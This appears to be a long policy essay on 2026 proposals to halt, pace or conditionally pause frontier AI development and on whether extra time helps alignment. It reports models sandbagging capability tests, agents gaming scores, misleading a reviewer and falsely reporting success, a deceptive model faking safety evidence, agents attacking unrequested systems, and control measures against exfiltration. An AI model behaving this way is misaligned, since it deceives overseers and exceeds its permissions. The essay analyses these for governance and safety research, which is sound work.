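The parties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or stayed outside the treaty. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The others could still attack it if it then worked towards superintelligence.

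Any country can request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. This is a weakness in the current draft, because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments were not ready to sign such a treaty in 2025, and they sketch a gradual route to it. The United States and China might begin by promising not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other essential services. They could later warn each other of large training runs, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and test methods of inspection. They would bring the full limits into force only after that. Some political support has since appeared.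 World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

The treaty has no expiry date. The suggested conditions for lifting its restrictions are that alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and that experts agree their methods would work on superintelligence. Strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the new systems should also be in place. World leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. These conditions are demanding, and because the council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the halt in place after the other thought they had been met.

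### Why not wait and halt later?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities. Yudkowsky made a similar point in TIME in March 2023, when he explained why he had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He thought the letter asked for too little and that the important thresholds might not be obvious. A government that waits for a clear sign might get it only after the dangerous system exists. Shulman's hope that frightening evidence will make governments more ready to act therefore carries a risk. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

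No government can be sure that transformative AI is more than 20 years away. If it could, the risk of someone building it unexpectedly would not be a reason to stop now. Suppose that experts expect superintelligence in 25 years, but that each year there is a 1% chance of someone building it unexpectedly. Waiting five years to stop then carries a risk of about 5%, and waiting twenty years about 18%. In the eleventh year, the risk passes the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. On these invented numbers, a government should stop long before the expected date. How long before depends on how much risk it will accept and how much it trusts the forecast, so uncertainty supports a wide safety margin but not necessarily a moratorium now.

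The draft also insists on stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. Until then, inspectors mainly have to prevent large training runs. Afterwards they must also control what people do with the finished model, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. The problem is worst if the model can do AI research, since it could find algorithms that need fewer chips, helping its users evade the compute limits. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think it was obvious that existing models could substantially speed up this research, but models have advanced a great deal since then.

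This is a strong argument for a deadline, but it doesn't settle how early to act. If AI able to replace researchers is more than 20 years away, governments could halt development in ten years and still be in time. They would need to be careful as the deadline approached, because a model that fell well short of replacing a remote worker could still help specialists find better algorithms. Monitoring could therefore become difficult years before transformative AI arrives.

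Scher and colleagues' remaining reason is that every year of waiting puts more chips in more places, so a longer timeline strengthens their case. They think that large secret government data centres probably did not exist in 2025 but might appear as states recognise what superintelligence would mean for their power. Twenty years would also give other countries time to develop their own chip industries, and inspectors could no longer rely on watching a few companies. But governments can start tracking chips without a halt, as they would in the early stages of Scher and colleagues' plan. The spread of chips is therefore a reason to stop development now only if governments will not accept controls on hardware alone.

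### Why for decades?

Scher and colleagues think alignment is probably a hard technical problem in which people will struggle to be confident of any solution. They say a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They don't claim to know that the work will take decades, but they want a treaty that can last that long if necessary and that leaders can end sooner if they come to think a shorter halt is acceptable. They also expect governments to need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solve alignment quickly. They argue that using AI to do the alignment research might not make a short pause sufficient, because early systems might be neither capable nor trustworthy enough.

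This answer assumes that superintelligence may be close, in which case a halt of decades would turn a few years of research time into many. If transformative AI is more than 20 years away, researchers have at least two decades even without a treaty. A ban on superintelligence alone that lasted the 20 years *A Narrow Path* proposes would expire before anyone could build superintelligence, so only the limits on weaker systems would delay anything.

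An early halt does not necessarily give researchers more time than a late one. Suppose that superintelligence needs another 25 years of development and that governments stop all progress for 20 years. Superintelligence arrives in year 45 whether the halt starts today or in year 20, because a halt that starts in year 20 still leaves five years of development after it ends. An early halt protects people if superintelligence actually needs less than 25 years of development, while a late one gives them two decades of improving AI first and lets alignment researchers study more advanced models during the halt. This assumes that both halts are equally effective and that development resumes exactly where it stopped.

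Even if advanced AI is far off, alignment may still be unsolved when the danger approaches, so there is still a case for being able to halt development for decades. But this is not a reason to start the halt now. To justify an immediate halt, supporters have to rely on the possibility that the forecast is wrong or that a late halt would be impossible to enforce.

### What a halt costs and who would hold power

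Scher and colleagues accept that a moratorium has drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets. The authors also call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think this case requires them. If advanced AI is far off, the lost benefits are larger, because governments would forgo many years of general-purpose AI that was not yet dangerous.

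They also accept that governments could abuse the treaty. It would gather AI chips into central sites, let officials monitor training and allow states to track researchers. An authoritarian government could use the same powers to control its critics. They suggest safeguards such as putting authority under several countries, defining it narrowly and making its use transparent. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. These precedents show that governments can take such powers, but give little reassurance about how they would use them.

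They mainly reply that continuing on the present course is more dangerous for freedom. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. They could gain an economic and military advantage that nobody else could ever overcome. A halt would give people time to create institutions that could govern such a system.

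This reply works best if alignment is fairly easy, because superintelligence gives a handful of people lasting power only if it obeys them. If alignment is as hard as the case for a moratorium assumes, the builders lose control along with everyone else, and the alternative to a halt is human disempowerment or extinction rather than a corporate dictatorship. A supporter can still defend the treaty in that case by saying that some risk of authoritarian rule is better than extinction, which is how Martin and colleagues rank the two. People unsure how hard alignment is have reason to worry about both outcomes. But in the cases where alignment fails, avoiding a greater concentration of power should not count as an additional benefit of a halt.

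The treaty would also shift power between countries. The United States and China could amend it between themselves, while governments outside the coalition could not freely buy AI chips or build up an independent supply. The council would judge whether an attack on a data centre had been justified, and either superpower could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement has to reflect who leads in AI, and that the council could admit more members. PauseAI would spread authority more widely through a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations, which would require more governments to agree. Its *Mitigating pause failures* also rejects putting AI development under a single organisation because that would create a single point of failure.

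The monitoring would begin with the treaty, whereas an aligned superintelligence would concentrate power only when somebody built it, perhaps decades from now. Scher and colleagues try to confine the monitoring to large clusters and a few specialists. But if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, ordinary computers could eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. PauseAI suggests limiting the publication of new training algorithms with methods like those governments use against illegal pornography. The longer a halt has to last, the more people's privacy depends on these limits on research working.

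## The case for developing now and stopping later

A conditional halt would stop AI development only when it reaches a chosen point. People would keep the benefits of AI until then, and alignment researchers would get extra time once the systems they most need to study exist. The policy fails if nobody recognises the chosen point soon enough, or if the people in charge reach it and carry on. Several plans from 2026 take this approach, although some would only slow development.

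### From a late pause to repeated checkpoints

People argued about this in 2023, after an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Some who shared the signers' worries, such as Shulman, preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous. Karnofsky promoted company policies that tied a pause to evidence of danger. Critics suspected that companies accepted these policies because they did not have to stop yet, and that they would always find reasons to delay stopping.

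Karnofsky's *We're not ready* also describes how a badly designed pause could speed up progress. Suppose a government bans large training runs but lets companies keep improving their algorithms, buying chips and refining models they have already trained. When the ban ends, or a company finds a way to scale up that the ban doesn't cover, progress could be much faster than if there had been no pause. A late halt would have to close these loopholes quickly, when companies had the most to gain from using them.

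In March 2026, Carlsmith divided the work of holding AI back into three tasks: stopping dangerous development ("red-lighting"), making progress on safety, and approving the next step when it is safe enough ("greenlighting"). An indefinite ban on nearly all AI development accomplishes only the first. Carlsmith thinks such a ban might still be worthwhile if further progress were extremely dangerous. But he doubts it would last for decades, because too many actors could develop AI, a new government might leave the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to check research on algorithms. If the time is limited, he wants researchers to spend it working on real AI systems, and to have AI do much of the alignment research. He also expects governments to be less willing to adopt a ban with no plan for approving further development.

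Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated checkpoints to a single pause. Suppose developers have models that can work unaided for a day and want to build models that can work for a month. They would have to meet a safety standard first, and then a new one before going further. Nobody would assume that a single pause had solved alignment for good, or that the old race had to resume unchanged afterward. Officials could also adjust the standard, presumably by relaxing it, if unapproved projects were catching up.

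This approach is a slower form of cooperative development as long as developers can meet the standards, and it becomes a halt when they can't. If alignment is very hard, the halt could last indefinitely. The more worrying possibility is that developers pass a checkpoint when they shouldn't. At difficulty levels 8 and 9, methods that worked on every earlier model may fail on the next. A checkpoint would then protect people only if the standard required developers to understand why their methods should work on the stronger model.

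### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a later halt is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors for AI Futures Project. It recommends a policy through a year-by-year story. The authors think most AI policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, so they tried it with their own. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for *Plan A*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the authors assume the American government makes only good decisions, but have other governments behave as they realistically would.

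In the story told in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, starting with a temporary pause in research that makes AI more capable. Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and send inspectors to the factories. They also trace existing chips, which the summary estimates would let them find 98.5% of the total. All these chips go to licensed data centres that both sides can audit, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to get ready. A separate server can rerun a data centre's work to check that the data leaving it came from approved models and code.

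The missing 1.5% of chips limits how slowly the agreed programme can move. The authors calculate that a government hiding that many chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They want to finish the dangerous part of the transition before such a government could do that.

From the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models in the licensed data centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together and by the same amount. People everywhere can use the models. Economic growth becomes so fast that it could start another arms race. If the two economies began at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

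In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities, at about the level of the best human experts. Companies keep using the models they have, and billions of copies work on alignment. Because these models may not be aligned, safety depends mainly on "control", which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Connections to the data centres are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search staff for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor the models and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build some misaligned models on purpose, under very tight restrictions, to learn how they behave.

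The researchers first aim to make the models trustworthy enough to do honest alignment work. They can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, they replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, which is roughly what a world at difficulty level 9 would require. Around 2040, once people are very sure of the result, governments give aligned AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, but keep control of ordinary policy. Development towards superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. Alexander explains that this timing suits the narrative, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI needs that long to be sure.

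Plan A therefore starts with a brief pause, continues with cooperative development until the mid-2030s, and then imposes a moratorium of about five years on anything stronger. The authors also considered a much longer halt, which they call Plan S. One of them told a reader of AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". They chose the shorter halt mainly because they expect a long one to collapse or be overtaken by a secret project.

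The authors wrote for a world in which companies build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If it is more than 20 years away, a ceiling at the level of the best human experts would restrict nobody for a long time, so agreeing to it now would mean giving up little. Unlike a fixed date, a ceiling on capability takes effect whenever AI reaches it. The agreement's other parts would adapt less well to a long timeline, because the authors don't expect governments to be able to track chips forever.

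### Open research as a way of making rules

Once the two governments can see into each other's data centres, they still have to decide what to allow there. Plan A proposes "total research transparency". Roughly, everyone can see anything that an AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design, and can run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data stay secret, and even the researchers have no direct access to the weights.

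Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains why this would help. METR recently compiled a report on the risk that AI companies might lose control of their models. It had to show the companies that each question was obviously linked to that risk, so it could not ask them to describe their training in detail. The companies could also black out parts of their answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

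With open research, outsiders could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Rules could also be less precise. For example, many companies say they do not intend to put "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, because that might teach the model to hide what it is doing. This is hard to turn into an exact rule, but researchers at a rival company could recognise a clear violation by reading the training code.

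If AI research were made public, companies would lose most of their valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. The blog's author expects governments to settle for a narrower system based on outside auditors. A commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* adds that publishing research is irreversible, so a plan that may need correcting should avoid it.

Openness could also spread a discovery that made dangerous AI cheap to train. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to punish researchers who share new ideas, because most fields advance through free exchange. Plan A tries to hold back better algorithms and get most of its progress from additional chips, but it would not punish researchers for sharing ideas. An author replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might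 not save the agreement either, because if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other's knowledge.

If alignment is hard, a leak is more dangerous, because whoever used the algorithm wouldn't be able to control the result. But researchers would also need outsiders more to help find their mistakes. Governments could reasonably start by publishing only their safety research and letting auditors see the rest, since they can't take back what they publish.

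### Pacing instead of halting

Much of the 2026 debate has been about "pacing", which usually means slowing AI progress without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

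Amodei wants to act now because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic immediately adopted the plan for evaluators, as Nolan (2026) reported on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he is proposing slower cooperative development.

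In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. These limits might amount to a partial halt, because they would rule out one kind of progress while companies continued with others.

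Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Such a company could benefit from rules that preserve its lead, even if its concern about the danger is genuine. Legally required evaluators would partly answer this objection if the companies did not choose them.

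AI Futures Project has worked out in more detail how a government could enforce a slower pace. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the American government to support international tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responded with four measures that the United States could begin alone:

- The government could make companies use all their compute to serve customers. This would be a temporary halt, because companies would have none left for training.
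- It could slow development by reserving fixed shares of compute, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish that research, so any company that secretly used its safety share to make models more capable would be helping its competitors.
- It could let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. This would slow development most if AI was improving rapidly, and would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.
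- It could set a maximum level of risk for each company, which would slow development or stop it, depending on how dangerous it was.

The temporary halt has a gap like the ones Karnofsky described. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The halt also could not last long, since the authors estimate that China would catch up about a year after the United States stopped. Carlsmith calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead", because a country that acts alone can gain only as much time as its lead allows.

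### What to measure

Inspectors need a trigger they can measure before the danger arrives. AI Futures Project would slow development sharply at about the "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The team's median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting the slowdown sooner would clearly be good, while others thought it would make little difference or help slightly. Companies are unlikely to test for the milestone by firing their engineers, so officials would need a substitute they could test.

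One proposal is to measure capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and to include some private tests that companies can't prepare for. Auditors would have to see results for internal models as well as those on sale. A company could still train a model to do badly in tests and keep its real abilities for internal use. To catch this, auditors could train the model further on the same kind of task, which should bring out hidden ability. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

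A simpler measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. Better predictions give a lower number. But developers usually train a model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. A company under a perplexity limit could therefore make its model much better at writing software or running experiments without improving its text prediction.

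MIRI's draft treaty limits compute, which is easier to count and harder to fake than a test score, but a fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. It makes sense to limit both compute and test scores, with the compute limit as a check on companies whose models do suspiciously badly in tests. Carlsmith also warns against treating capability as a single scale, because narrow or less autonomous systems might provide many of the benefits without the same danger. A limit based on one overall score could restrict a useful medical system but allow a model with a single dangerous skill.

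### A limit on risk

Capability is only a proxy for danger, so AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. A company would have to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that its plans are safe enough. Independent assessors with extensive access would estimate the chance that the company's work over a given period would lead to catastrophe, and the government would not allow that chance to exceed a set maximum.

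One example covers the period between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. In the example, assessors estimate that this period would last 18 months at full speed and bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The safety-case rules would lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If there were three frontier companies, each could run an average risk of roughly 1% a month. The figures are the authors' judgements, chosen "for the sake of example", and the authors say they are highly uncertain about how hard alignment is and how fast AI would advance.

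Under a monthly limit, the total risk also depends on how long development takes. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the total risk would reach 40% after about 17 months and almost 60% after 30 months. If the government prolonged development, it would therefore have to tighten the monthly limit, or the extra time could make catastrophe more likely.

Few people would call a 40% chance of takeover a success. The authors describe a risk of 1% a month as "enormously high" and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight-hours. But their example shows what one country might achieve with a rival close behind, and they expect an international agreement to gain years or possibly decades.

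A limit on risk slows companies more as the danger grows, whereas fixed shares of compute provide most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to withdraw a misaligned model or choose a safer design that needs ten times as much compute. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessors' subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Auditors can check shares of compute much more objectively.

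If alignment is extremely hard, another reason to prefer a capability limit is that it still works when nobody can tell whether a model is aligned. A safety case depends on evidence, and a deceptive model might provide reassuring evidence until it was too late. Governments that suspect alignment is very hard should therefore require a safety case before raising the limit, but should not automatically remove the limit when a safety case is persuasive.

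### Whether anyone would stop in time

AI Futures Project accepts that waiting might fail. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone chosen to trigger a halt, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Governments can reduce this risk by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level and testing models during training, but a larger safety margin means an earlier halt. The right margin depends more on how fast AI could advance as it nears the dangerous level than on how many years away that level is. A trigger that would be safe if AI took several years to get from there to the dangerous level could be useless if it took two months.

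Governments may also change their minds about stopping, and Plan A's story contains a good reason for them to do so. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that a yearly payment to every citizen, funded by AI-driven growth, rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Governments would then have to stop raising the ceiling just after voters had seen what stronger AI could do for them. The models already in use would continue to create wealth, which would make the halt less painful. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and Plan A would give people far more growth than most expect from AI. Still, voters would probably accept this limit more readily if they thought stronger models would kill them than if they merely thought it possible.

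Carlsmith expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms people's lives and evidence of danger accumulates. He cites Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised at least 60 million people. The comparison shows what governments can do once they take a threat seriously, but it gives less reason to think they will take the danger from AI seriously before a disaster, since the Allies were responding to countries that had already attacked their neighbours.

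Preparation could make it easier to stop development after a late change of mind. AI Futures Project recommends trial runs, including a requirement that companies devote 5–20% of their compute to open safety research. Early practice would set a precedent and teach officials how to enforce stricter rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare methods of verification. But someone would still have to decide whether an unusual reading from a data centre was an accounting error or a secret project, and might be under great pressure to choose the harmless explanation.

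Some critics think this allows too much development. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a complete ban on new models, and put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control at 98% if companies kept advancing in anything like their present way. Another reader, on the project's blog, thought Plan A already went too far because it would be an unprecedented government intrusion into the economy and research. A conditional halt can't avoid this trade-off, because the longer it allows development to continue, the more it has to monitor that development to be able to stop it.

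If transformative AI is decades away, the trigger also has to stay in force through several changes of government before anyone needs it. Officials who have raised a limit five times without harm will be tempted to raise it a sixth time. Plan A's ceiling offers some protection because it can't be raised unless both governments agree. A government that wanted to continue would have to persuade its rival or openly break the agreement, whereas under a promise to stop later it could continue by doing nothing.

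## Whether extra time makes alignment solvable

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks alignment researchers need more time, but they disagree about when extra time would be useful. The answer depends on why alignment is hard. A year spent studying today's models may be much less useful than a year spent studying far stronger ones, or it may be just as useful if researchers can find the missing ideas without strong models.

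### Three meanings of "very hard"

Alignment might be *slow*, meaning that researchers could solve it with enough time, regardless of which models exist. For example, they might need a mathematical theory of how learning systems generalise that takes forty years to work out on paper and in small experiments. It might be *model-dependent*, meaning that researchers can solve it only by studying models stronger than today's, because weaker models don't have the failures that matter. Or it might be *unsolvable*. Martin's difficulty scale puts the unsolvable case at level 10 but doesn't distinguish between the other two. At level 8, researchers need a theory before anyone builds a dangerous system, but the scale doesn't specify whether they could find it without strong models to experiment on.

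If transformative AI is 30 years away, researchers have 30 years to work on alignment even without a halt. A theory that takes 25 years would arrive in time, and one that takes 40 would need a ten-year halt, which could start as late as year 29. A slow problem with a long timeline therefore favours continuing development and halting later if necessary. Level 9 is a partial exception because developers have to abandon deep learning for another kind of AI. Twenty more years of investment in deep learning could make that change much harder, and an early halt might push money and talent towards the alternatives. But governments could fund the alternatives without stopping anyone, so this is only a modest reason to halt early.

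If alignment is model-dependent, an early halt does little for research, because researchers would spend it studying models from which they can't learn what they need to know. Shulman's preference for a late pause fits this case best. Developers would continue until models are strong enough to be informative but still weak enough to contain, then stop or slow down a great deal while people study them. This only works if models become informative before they become dangerous. Otherwise, nobody can do the necessary experiments safely, and for practical purposes the problem is unsolvable by this route.

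If alignment is unsolvable, a halt could still save everyone's lives, but states could never safely lift it, so a moratorium would in effect become a permanent ban. Extra time for research would not produce a solution, so it is no reason to begin such a ban decades early. The right date would depend on what people lose by stopping and on whether states could still enforce a ban that began late.

So on a long timeline, none of the three cases gives a strong research-based reason to halt now. As the danger approaches, a halt may be unnecessary if alignment is solvable but slow, but it must be well timed if alignment research depends on the models available, and permanent if alignment is unsolvable.

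### Whether research needs strong models

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argued that a pause would make alignment research worse. People almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they have to observe its behavior, correct it and try again. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers doing this with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align pretty well. Users could trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things, but Belrose considered this a lack of robustness rather than misalignment, because a well-meaning person can be tricked too.

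Belrose also gave the example of alignment research before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. MIRI led much of the theoretical work and later admitted that it had failed. Stuart Russell's "assistance games", another programme of that period, is now considered largely irrelevant to deep learning by most researchers. Belrose expected a pause to bring back this "winter", and thought plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

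The years before 2020 are an imperfect guide to a pause, because researchers then had no general-purpose models, while during a pause they would still have the existing ones. MIRI's failure doesn't show that theory is useless, because if alignment is a slow problem, we would expect a small group to fail in its first couple of decades.

Events since 2023 support Belrose's general argument better than Belrose's view of GPT-4. Amodei points out that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Their successors can, so researchers can now study failures that GPT-4 was too weak to have. People had predicted some of these failures, as Martin did in the 2023 scale, but predicting a failure didn't give anyone a way to fix it.

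Unlike Belrose, Amodei had concluded by September 2026 that AI development should slow down. In 2025 he had written of AI progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He still thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He compares working on the alignment of the models available then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

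This argument depends on knowing when the bacteria stage is over, but in 2030 somebody could say that the models of 2026 were bacteria too. Amodei's claim is most convincing if dangerous AI is close, as he thinks, because it will then probably resemble what companies have now. If transformative AI is more than twenty years away, and particularly if it depends on a method nobody has invented, his objection to a pause in 2023 is also a fairly good objection to a pause in 2026.

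Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection. They expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that people could not recover from a failure, so studying weaker models, however carefully, would prepare researchers for the wrong problems. Belrose expected progress to be gradual, with each model only modestly stronger than the last, so that developers could use well-tested models to help align the next. They disagree about whether lessons from weaker models stop applying at some level of ability. Belrose agreed that a sudden jump would be very dangerous, and thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from that possibility.

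### AI that does alignment research

Strong models might also do alignment research themselves. If they did it well, they might take a few years to solve a problem that would take people forty. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be capable or trustworthy enough, and experiments in 2026 tested both doubts.

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports an experiment on "weak-to-strong" supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI cleverer than they are. The score is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days using small open-weight models and reached 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

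This result did not last. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its title that the results then "vanished in production". The agents also exploited flaws in the scoring in ways Anthropic had not anticipated. Anthropic concluded that AI can already do useful research on problems with a clear score, and that designing good tests is becoming the main difficulty.

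In a larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten failures that already have tests, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model, and shared their results. Each training run took about half an hour, and the agents continued for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one benchmark from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

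On that hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150.

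Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, which could test about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Still, starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that the agents no longer need much guidance on problems of this kind.

The same researchers then had a weaker model align a stronger one, which cooperative development would need AI to do repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tested more than fifty solutions in about 60 hours. With about 2,400 training examples, the best scored an impressive 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on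 the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the experiment tested only a very small step up in capability, and it covered only failures that somebody had already described.

The researchers searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same model in case it scored higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the system reviewing its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported method. That is a good record for agents that are not trying very hard to avoid detection, but Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that pushed harder for a high score could tamper with the scoring or select only its best runs.

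A more serious problem arises even if every AI agent is honest. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that honest AI researchers could still produce a convincing but badly mistaken answer about whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can put a dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much this evidence shows about the model's goals. Human judgement on this is unreliable. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

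A large amount of research may not help if it all rests on the same assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share many assumptions, and some may be hard for a human reviewer to notice.

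In other sciences, later experiments usually expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake could be the release of a misaligned system. They also cite results on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch this behaviour fairly easily because they know the tasks are impossible, an advantage they will not have with an unsolved problem in alignment.

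AI researchers would also have to work out what people want when nobody can write it all down. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) compares how models perform when given every requirement of a task and when they have to infer some from the project. When requirements were missing, the success rate of every frontier model fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Even with full instructions, the success rate was 49% on research tasks, compared with 89% on software tasks. Feedback also helped less on research. After four attempts at partly specified tasks, the models reached 57% of the best possible result on research and 87% on software. This is partly a lack of ability, which stronger models may overcome, and a model that misunderstands its instructions is not necessarily misaligned. But the results are a bad sign for any plan to hand over alignment research to AI soon, since alignment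 is a research problem whose requirements nobody can fully state.

Scher and colleagues' doubt therefore looks too pessimistic about failures people can measure but reasonable about the rest. AI can already find better training methods than experienced researchers do in a day, provided somebody has built a reliable test. On a long timeline, that is a reason not to halt before AI has become a good research assistant, though not yet a reason to expect it to solve the hardest part of alignment. Carlsmith supports serious work on making automated researchers safe even if alignment turns out to be hard, but adds that the amount of time still matters when AI does most of the research.

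### What training hides

Belrose was also optimistic in 2023 because neural networks are "white boxes". Researchers can read and change every number in an AI model, whereas nobody can observe or adjust every connection in a person's brain. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses this access to adjust all the numbers in whatever direction improves performance. Belrose therefore thought it almost impossible for a model to trick the training process. If a model were secretly planning to kill somebody, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, since such plans don't help earn good ratings.

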